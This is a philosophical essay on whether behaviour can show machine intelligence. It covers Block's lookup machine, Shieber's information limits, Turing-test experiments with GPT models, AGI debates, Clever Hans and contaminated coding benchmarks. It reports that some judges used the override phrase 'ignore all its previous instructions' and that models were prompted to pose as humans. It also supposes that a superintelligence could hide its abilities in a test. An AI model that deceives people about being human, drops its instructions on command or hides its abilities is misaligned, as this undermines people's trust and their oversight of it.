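Anyone who takes this line has to find a difference between the machine's behaviour and an intelligent person's. One possible difference is that the machine's words are connected only with other words. A tape recorded last year contains no informed answer to a question about this morning's news, and the machine can't tell you whether it is raining. Block thinks the programmers could handle the news by choosing a character who has been out of touch, like Robinson Crusoe, since an intelligent person can be ignorant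 of current events. The robot version would mention the rain when its camera showed it.

Another possible objection is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, while a person could carry on. Block answers that people run out too. Few could sit a Turing test that lasted ninety years, and none could sit one that lasted five hundred, while the programmers could in principle fill a tape for a test of any length. A behaviourist may say that a person would go on for ever if she didn't get tired, forget things or die. Block agrees that this is probably true. But to state it properly, the behaviourist has to distinguish the part of her mind that handles language from her memory and motivation, and then he is talking about what goes on inside her. Block's answer seems the stronger one, because if the tape lasts as long as any human life, it is hard to find a fault in the machine's behaviour.

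McDermott rejects the conclusion that the machine is stupid. He admits that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, but he thinks they focus on the small program that searches the table when they should consider the whole table. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them. If an automatic procedure did this thoroughly enough to the model of a mind, it would produce a gigantic table. McDermott argues that we should grant this table whatever mental states we would grant the original program, because the table is only an optimised version of that program with a shorter lifespan.

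This argument weakens the comparison with a toaster, but it is less convincing as a case for saying that the table thinks. The procedure that fills in the replies presumably has to do much of the work that the original program would have done in each conversation. That work is finished before the judge arrives, as it would be if Aunt Bertha had recorded all her answers and died. McDermott's supporters can still ask why it should matter when the work was done.

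### How long the list would be

Block knew that his list would be impossibly long. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the branches, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

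The judge needs far less than an hour. Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The figure is low because much of English is predictable (after a "q", a "u" adds almost no information). A judge who types sixty words a minute adds about five bits every second, and each bit doubles the number of branches.

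| Time the judge spends typing | Unpredictable bits | Branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 5 | 32 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1 minute | 300 | 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | more than 10⁴⁵¹ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole branch, the list for a single minute would require the atoms of twenty billion such universes.

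Shieber's own calculation, from 2007, starts from the amount of information that the universe could hold. Nobody could store anything in a region less than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because the energy needed to retrieve it would collapse the region into a black hole. One bit in every region of that size, throughout the part of the universe that can affect us, comes to at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he generously raises to 10²⁰⁰. A lookup table covering everything the judge might say would exceed this limit after about 670 bits of the judge's input, or 140 words. That takes under a minute at Shieber's assumed speaking rate of 200 words a minute, and a little over two minutes at typing speed. He also mentions a much lower estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, 10⁹⁰ bits, which the table would exceed after almost exactly one minute of typing.

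These limits barely depend on the exact physical estimates. If the universe could hold a billion times as much as Lloyd estimates, the typist would need six more seconds. If Shieber's figure were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the limit further by accounting for the time signals take to travel. A store the size of the universe could take billions of years to reply. Shieber calculates that if a signal must reach the edge of the store and return before the test ends, even a store of maximum density has enough capacity for only 27 seconds of speech. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would have enough for less than six seconds, which is barely time for the judge to ask a question.

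### What a few conversations can prove

These figures don't yet rule out that a machine which passes is using a list, because a machine with a short list could pass if the judge happened to ask only what was on it. The judge has to draw a conclusion from a few conversations about all the others she might have had. To justify this step, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science.

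In an interactive proof, one person convinces another of a claim by answering questions that the other chooses at random. Suppose Peter tells Victoria that two huge networks, each with thousands of points joined by lines, have different patterns of connections. Checking this directly would take her far too long, so she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the patterns differ and Peter can recognise them, he will always be right. If they are the same, the drawing gives him no clue and he can only guess. He then has one chance in two of fooling her once, one in four of doing so twice running, and less than one in a million of doing so twenty times running. By repeating the test, Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes, although she never gets a deductive proof.

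In Shieber's treatment of the Turing test, a machine counts as having a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations of a given length. If the judge picks conversations at random, a machine without this capacity has less than one chance in 500 of replying sensibly in as many as three-quarters of a hundred conversations, and about one chance in 10²⁷ of doing so well over a thousand.

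A machine that handles half of all one-minute conversations by lookup needs half of the full list. The full list has 2³⁰⁰ entries, so half of it has 2²⁹⁹, which is no easier to store. So if the machine keeps doing well, it is not working by lookup, unless it has been extremely lucky or physicists are badly wrong about how much the universe can hold.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption of random choice, since human judges don't choose evenly from all possible conversations. They say hello, ask about the weather and try questions they have read in articles about the Turing test, and a fairly short list of prepared replies would cover much of this. For Shieber's argument to apply, a judge has to ask unpredictable questions, such as how three nouns picked at random from a dictionary might be useful in a flood.

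Block suggested that a hybrid with a modest number of stored trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. Shieber has ruled out pure memorising, but not every such hybrid. He also hasn't shown that a machine that passes by other means must be intelligent, and he says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

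### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block's main answer to the point about size is that size makes no difference. To say that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies is to make a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. Similarly, we can refute the definition of a bachelor as a man who lives alone by describing a married lighthouse keeper who lives alone, without having to find one.

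Block thought the machine might be physically possible after all. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the limits on information hold however finely matter divides. Block also suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words, but this only slows the growth in the number of branches. If each word carried just two unpredictable bits, the typist would still reach 2³⁰⁰ branches in two and a half minutes.

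A behaviourist could instead amend the definition to require that the system reply sensibly without its resource needs growing exponentially. Dennett urged this change on Block in 1978. Block regards it as a surrender because it puts a condition on how the system works inside. He is right, but Shieber's argument shows that a judge who knows some physics can find out by talking to a system whether it meets the condition.

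Block doubts, in any case, that the amendment would exclude every impostor. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to type whatever you would have typed. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it avoids a combinatorial explosion. He was inclined to say that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating trajectories. He has much less support from intuition here than he did with the tape, because the simulation contains a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain while you think. He made a similar suggestion about a computer that simulates your psychology, but Shieber reports that Block later said that suggestion went too far.

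Block therefore shows, at least to anyone who shares his verdict on the machine, that intelligence cannot be defined as the ability to behave intelligently. But Shieber is right about behaviour as evidence, because a judge who has heard good answers to several minutes of surprising questions has no reason to worry that the machine is reading from a complete list. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in much this way. On their reading, Turing claimed that any machine that does well in the game actually thinks, not that it would think in every possible world, so an impossible machine does not refute his claim.

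### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room argument has a much broader target than Block's, though the two look similar and *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes the man in the room as using a lookup table. Block objects to a machine that only matches strings, and thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Searle's man can follow rules of any complexity, including those of a program that plans and learns, and Searle would still deny that following them produces any understanding.

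According to the systems reply to Searle, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, which includes the man, the rules and the records of the conversation. The man need not understand Chinese any more than a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's ignorance doesn't show whether the system he is running understands. Block reports a related warning from the philosopher William Lycan that someone the size of a molecule, standing inside a brain, would see molecules bouncing about and might think it absurd that they could add up to an experience.

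McDermott similarly defends the table by arguing that we should judge the whole instead of the part that does the searching. But that doesn't settle what the judgement should be. A rich program as a whole may well be doing something that deserves to be called reasoning, while Block's machine as a whole is a list and a way of searching it.

### Are language models lookup machines?

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Critics often say it only retrieves what was in that text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating this charge as a null hypothesis, to be kept until the evidence refutes it.

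They had some reason to take it seriously. They were writing about OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training text probably ran to trillions of word pieces and included dialogues by hundreds of millions of people. Networks of this general kind can memorise the labels of millions of items even when researchers assign those labels at random, leaving no rule to learn. In lawsuits against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and others documented long passages that its models had reproduced word for word. A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training may be recalling the answers, which is why contaminated benchmarks are such a worry.

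The size argument rules out the most extreme form of the charge, that a language model stores a separate reply for everything a judge might say. Millière and Buckner put the largest models at about 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learnt. At sixteen bits each, these hold about 2⁴⁴ bits. If a judge types five unpredictable bits a second, the number of possible messages exceeds 2⁴⁴ within nine seconds. It would exceed the number of bits in a model a thousand times larger only two seconds later.

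A system could still store many fragments and stitch them together. Yetman argues against this by citing experiments that tested models on cases they were unlikely to have seen. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules, and 99.99 per cent of the moves it produced were legal. They trained another version on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, so a list of its training games could not supply moves for the missing ones. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal.

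Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they scrambled the pairs at random. They then shifted all the names round together, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. These new pairs are unlikely to have been in the model's training text, yet it scored 36 per cent. It is hard to see how retrieval alone could explain either this result or the legal moves in Othello, although the model was far from mastering colour and legal moves are not necessarily good ones.

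Some critics suggest that the models retrieve by similarity instead of exact match. Yetman's example is a translator that has stored the French *chaton* for "kitten" but has never been given the word "kitty". By comparing pairs of letters, it finds that "kitten" is the stored word most similar to "kitty", and answers *chaton*. Yetman replies that this is no longer mere lookup, because the system responds to features it has learnt to pick out.

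That seems right, but it also shows what an extreme case Block's machine was. There could be a long series of systems between a machine that matches whole conversations exactly and one that reasons from general principles, each matching more loosely and cleverly than the last, and Block does not say where in the series intelligence begins. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are "more than mere Blockheads", since they can blend patterns from their training text into something new as well as repeat it. They add that one can't dismiss a model just by saying that it only predicts words, any more than one can deny that a piano makes harmony by saying that it only hits strings with hammers. But they don't think behaviour alone can settle what a model is capable of, and they want researchers to study how it processes information as well.

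## What have AI systems' results in Turing tests been taken to show?

Researchers who run Turing tests on language models often include ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to check whether the judges are too easily convinced. If judges regularly mistake ELIZA for a person, they probably aren't trying very hard.

ELIZA builds its replies from pieces of the user's sentence. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that a key word triggers a decomposition rule, which splits the sentence around that word. A reassembly rule then puts some of the pieces into a ready-made frame. If someone types "I am very unhappy these days", the program finds "I am", keeps whatever follows, and replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" It could apply the same rules to other sentences containing "I am", even nonsensical ones.

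Weizenbaum cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient imagines a purpose for the question rather than concluding that the therapist has never heard of boats. Later chatbots relied on similar excuses. Eugene Goostman, which persuaded a third of the judges at a London event in 2014 that it was human, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges were ready to forgive odd English and gaps in general knowledge.

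### The three-party experiments

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave each judge a five-minute conversation with one partner, either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. The title overstates the result, because a judge who met GPT-4 and real people equally often, and gave verdicts at these rates, would be right 56.5 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. In this format, a judge who thinks everyone is human would also pass every program.

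Turing's own format avoids the second problem, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this format with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each participant played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the human witness. The judge saw the two conversations side by side, with messages of at most 300 characters. After up to five minutes, the judge had to say which witness was human and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, and a typical game had eight messages.

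The machine witness was ELIZA or one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Every language model received some recent news, facts about the game, and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

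They then repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games, which nobody could end early. 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
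| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at picking out the human. GPT-4.5 with its persona exceeded this standard, as judges across both groups chose it over the actual human 73 per cent of the time. The claim that Llama passed is less secure. The students chose Llama 45 per cent of the time, which is not significantly below 50, but they played only 108 games, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. The students may have had a modest ability to spot Llama that the experiment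 was too small to detect.

Judges given three times as long still could not reliably tell the machines from people, though the machines did not look superhuman either. GPT-5's 59 per cent was only just distinguishable from chance. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but we cannot tell whether this was because the games were longer or because the model was different.

The results satisfy Turing's forecast that an ordinary judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 and Llama met this threshold even without the persona. Jones and Bergen cite previous three-party tests in which judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

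### What the judges asked

Most judges did not question the witnesses as Turing or Dennett had imagined. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went, and some cited only a feeling.

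A few judges typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions, a common trick for getting a language model to drop its role. These judges were right most often, either because the methods worked or because good judges happened to choose them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of both. Judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something a machine should know were usually right.

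Asking somebody what they did today hardly probes them at all, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether Dennett's quick-probe assumption is true. They do suggest that familiarity with AI alone wouldn't help much, since judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or often used chatbots, were no more accurate than the others. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts, letting judges practise with feedback, and running games of an hour or more. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classical test covers only a narrow range of natural conversation, and proposes one with several humans and several AI systems.

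The scores also fail to rank systems by intelligence. Judges chose GPT-4o as the human 21 per cent of the time and ELIZA 23 per cent, although GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or differs from their idea of a machine. This explains how a program could seem more human than real people, who don't always match the stereotype.

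GPT-4o's failure is another false negative, so it does not weaken the case for treating a pass as good evidence of intelligence. A false positive would weaken it, but ELIZA, the obvious candidate, lost heavily in all three experiments.

### Whose achievement was the persona?

Without the persona, the strongest models did not reliably pass, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the result. They argue that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They add that a witness can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

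This last argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose both witnesses chat competently, but one makes typing errors. A judge who goes by style will pick that one as the human. The witness needed competence to be a plausible choice, but the judge picked it because of its errors.

The persona also contains an insight that the models lacked. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The researchers worked it out for them, partly by trial and error. Block said that his machine's puns belonged to its programmers. Something similar is true here, though to a much smaller extent, because the model still had to generate what the researchers' character would say to each new remark.

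The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a language model playing a suitable character can pass for a human stranger in a short typed conversation with someone who has no special training. This is alarming for anyone worried about fraud, but it is far from showing that the model can do most of what people can do.

### The argument from breadth

Gonçalves reports that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI, treated Turing's proposal as a criterion for machine intelligence and never considered holding actual tests. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models already have general intelligence, using conversation as only the first part of a broader case. The four academics work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

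They started from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they require both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those areas). They do not require a system to be perfect, know everything, think as humans do or surpass them, since no individual person meets such standards.

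Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

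They held that the best models had reached the first two levels. Very few people reach the third, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

The argument from this evidence to the conclusion is the inductive one that Moor gave for the Turing test. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. A detective who finds muddy footprints, a broken window and an empty safe infers a burglary because it explains all three better than unrelated accidents would. Likewise, general intelligence is supposed to explain a model's success in many fields better than any rival hypothesis.

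Chen and colleagues answered several objections by pointing to people who would fail the proposed standard. They answered the objection that a language model has no body by saying that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. Critics also complain that models confidently assert falsehoods, and Chen and colleagues replied that humans have false memories and biases too. Another objection is that models need vastly more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. They also argued that a system need not set its own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

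Some of these answers are better than others. The one about learning works if the question is what a system can do now, but fails if intelligence includes the ability to learn new things. The one about falsehoods misses a difference that a commenter on Daily Nous pointed out. A professor can usually warn you which of her answers are shaky, which gives you some idea of where the errors are, whereas the commenter thought a language model's errors were unpredictable. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the answer about bodies. If general intelligence means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, and some of that involves controlling a body, it can't be a human-centred prejudice to require such control. Chen and colleagues could drop those tasks from the definition, but then they would have to say which other tasks a system doesn't need to do.

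*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase, usually shortened to AGI, has become the name of an industry goal with many competing definitions, so a person might grant that a model's intelligence is general to some degree without agreeing that anyone has reached that goal.

### Is there a better explanation?

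The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, accepted that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but said that the inference must use everything we know. We can tell at a glance that the apples in a shop grew on a tree. If we learnt that people had spent years manufacturing convincing imitations of apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he thought, knowing that engineers built a language model to produce human-sounding text should make us slower to infer that it is intelligent.

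Maudlin is right that the same performance can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. But his analogy assumes that intelligence, like having grown on a tree, is entirely a matter of origin. We could find out whether the apples were nourishing by feeding them to somebody, without knowing where they grew. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no, because of the lookup machine. But that machine is a problem for definitions of intelligence, and gives us little reason to doubt a system that somebody has actually built.

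In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that we already know the mechanism by which language models generate text, and that it explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. To attribute intelligence to them, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

This is too much to ask of anything. If neuroscientists one day explained every human sentence by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had been intelligent. Nor does the fact that a model predicts the next word explain why its predictions include a correct proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four, admitted to Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

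### Many skills or one general ability?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, replied to the article in *Nature* and published a longer version in Marcus's newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI. They said that the term originally implied flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that this differs from doing well on a set of known tasks. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests, so high scores may reflect preparation. They cited a medical study in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, yet became unstable after slight changes to the questions.

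They also argued that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed on the ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models tended to give a confident answer. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) repeats Capraro's point that the same output can come from entirely different ways of forming a belief.

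These examples give good reason to distrust narrow tests, but they don't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at. The experimenters found the models' overconfidence by giving the models harder cases and observing what they did, and we could find the limits of the pigeons' ability in the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into the underlying processes. This goes too far, because much of their own evidence consists of behavioural differences. Their dispute with Chen and colleagues is largely about which behaviour to test.

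Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But firms can be slow to reorganise around a useful technology, and a person can be intelligent yet hard to employ. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks described the systems of early 2026 and was likely to become outdated quickly.

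The main question is whether success across many fields shows a general ability or just many trained skills. Suppose one student has learnt forty subjects by drilling past papers, and another can work things out. They might get the same marks on forty more past papers. Adding a forty-first subject would not distinguish them if the first student had drilled that one too. An examiner should set a kind of problem that neither has prepared for, or one that combines subjects in an unusual way. Success across many fields is evidence of a general ability only to the extent that it includes such problems.

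For the same reason, success at a higher tier doesn't guarantee success at the ones below it. A person who can solve doctoral problems in several sciences can almost certainly plan a dinner and admit when they are guessing, but a model might win an olympiad medal and still get a slightly reworded question wrong. Models that succeed at the expert level therefore still need to be tested on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. This is true, but a medal is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a model's.

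The hypothesis of many separate skills also has a difficulty. Language models can often answer questions that combine subjects in ways no developer planned, and they did better than chance on rearranged colour names that they are unlikely to have seen. Models have also found proofs for some open problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain these proofs as the result of rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, a view they attribute to mathematicians such as Terence Tao. But human mathematicians also do a lot of searching and recombining, and choosing which techniques to combine for an unsolved problem is not a skill that can be learned just by repeated practice.

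The evidence suggests that models have some general ability rather than just a collection of drilled skills. It doesn't establish that they can do almost every cognitive task that people can, which Chen and colleagues' own definition requires. A list of successes can't establish this, because the definition also depends on what the models fail to do.

### Giving up the human yardstick

Seven researchers, including José Hernández-Orallo and Katherine Collins, proposed in *Science* in August 2026 to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the University of Cambridge, lists the three questions they would ask instead: whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for its role, whether working with it empowers people or leads them to depend on it and lose their skills, and whether its use is good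 for society as a whole over the longer term.

The last two questions matter, but they are not about intelligence. A simple spreadsheet might do well on both, while a brilliant system that made its users lazy would do badly. The idea of a profile is more relevant here. It lists abilities that can vary independently, instead of placing every system above or below humans on a single scale. This suits language models, whose strengths are very uneven. It can also describe superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, as a profile far above the human one in almost every area.

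Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, kept imitation but did not require the target to be human. In their test, a judge of type B exchanges messages with a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another B or an A pretending to be a B. A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if the judge is right with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. In the ordinary Turing test, B is a human.

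If A can imitate B, and B can imitate C, it does not automatically follow that A can imitate C, because B and C are different judges and may ask different things. That conclusion is easier to prove when one outside judge, D, does all the judging. Suppose D is right at most 55 per cent of the time when A imitates B, and at most 55 per cent when B imitates C. If D also uses the same line of questioning in both cases, the two margins of 5 points above chance add up, so D can be right at most 60 per cent of the time when A imitates C.

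A very capable A can also fail for a trivial reason, such as not knowing a secret password that all Bs share and can ask for. French's "Flugblogs" question is somewhat similar. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore include a version of the test in which A may question a B beforehand. This lets A learn a fixed password, but an imitator might need a very long interview to learn the associations people form in childhood.

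In a trial with nine language models, the test scores ranked the models in an order broadly consistent with standard benchmarks, even though the test had no fixed set of questions. The models acting as judges looked for one another's stylistic habits, but they also asked about science and logic more often than human judges do. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and favourable to the test, since the models came from the same period and had probably been trained on each other's writing.

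The general test's most useful feature is that we can run it in both directions. In Turing's game, a superintelligence that hid its abilities would get the same results as an ordinary person. In the general test, we can also ask the person to imitate the superintelligence, and she would presumably fail. A pocket calculator beats her at arithmetic too, but neither could imitate the other, so the test would not rank either above the other.

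## When do test scores mislead, and what does looking inside add?

A test can record a system's answers correctly and still lead people to credit the system with the wrong ability. In 1904, Berlin newspapers reported on a horse called Clever Hans, who seemed able to add, read, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. He answered by tapping a hoof. A trick seemed unlikely, because his owner, Mr von Osten, believed in him and Hans also answered correctly when other people questioned him.

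### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues gave the horse each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. They then repeated the test with a total the questioner knew.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
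| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was so sharp that he could hear a question spoken inwardly, but Pfungst got correct answers without thinking the question at all. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he couldn't. A newspaper had reported that Hans could answer in blinders, but those were probably small enough for him to see past.

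Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst checked this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for three plus four, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen. If Pfungst bent down to make a note, Hans started tapping even though nobody had asked a question.

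The signal also explained some behaviour that people had taken as a sign of thought. Hans sometimes seemed to hesitate over the last tap, or to start one tap too many and then change his mind. This happened when the questioner's head moved a moment late, after Hans had already begun to raise or lower his hoof.

Pfungst did all this with a better behavioural test, without dissecting the horse or needing a theory of how horses' brains work. He looked for another possible source of the right answers, removed it while keeping everything else the same, and then used it to produce wrong answers at will. The public demonstrations had measured an unusual ability that spectators mistook for arithmetic. Hans reacted accurately, from as far as three and a half metres away, to a movement that most onlookers never noticed.

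### Leaked answers and faulty marking

A language model can also get the right answer without using the ability a test is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, made up of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed, and has to write the fix. A computer then runs tests the model has not seen. Some pass only if the fault is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

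OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from a larger collection. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark eighteen months later. OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

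The commonest flaw was a test that demanded one particular way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so they reject a perfectly good solution that calls it something else. In another, the description covers one fault and the tests check for three. These flaws make scores too low. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best model at the time scored 80.9. (The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the other 362 is probably lower.)

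GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it added the setting because it remembered it from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had one model question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's model recited both after seeing only a task's identification number.

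Test scores can be too high because a model remembers answers or too low because the marking is faulty, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can outscore a model that programs better but has never seen it. The audit exposed this mostly by reading the test and asking the models new questions, not by examining the models' internals.

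The obvious remedy is to test models on unpublished problems. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but the share of its public tasks that leading models solved rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. The rise could come from better programming or from greater exposure to the problems, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

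### Skill and experience

If a model scores highly on problems that are new to it, and the marking is fair, we know that it is skilled. But the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is not intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. With enough practice data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system would cope with a task for which it had little practice data.

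Two people might reach the same standard of Portuguese after a month's study, although one already spoke Spanish. An examiner who heard only their Portuguese would give them the same mark. To judge which is the better learner, the examiner would also need to know what languages each spoke beforehand. Applying Chollet's definition therefore requires some design inspection, at least of a system's origin. This is difficult for language models because their training text is vast and often secret.

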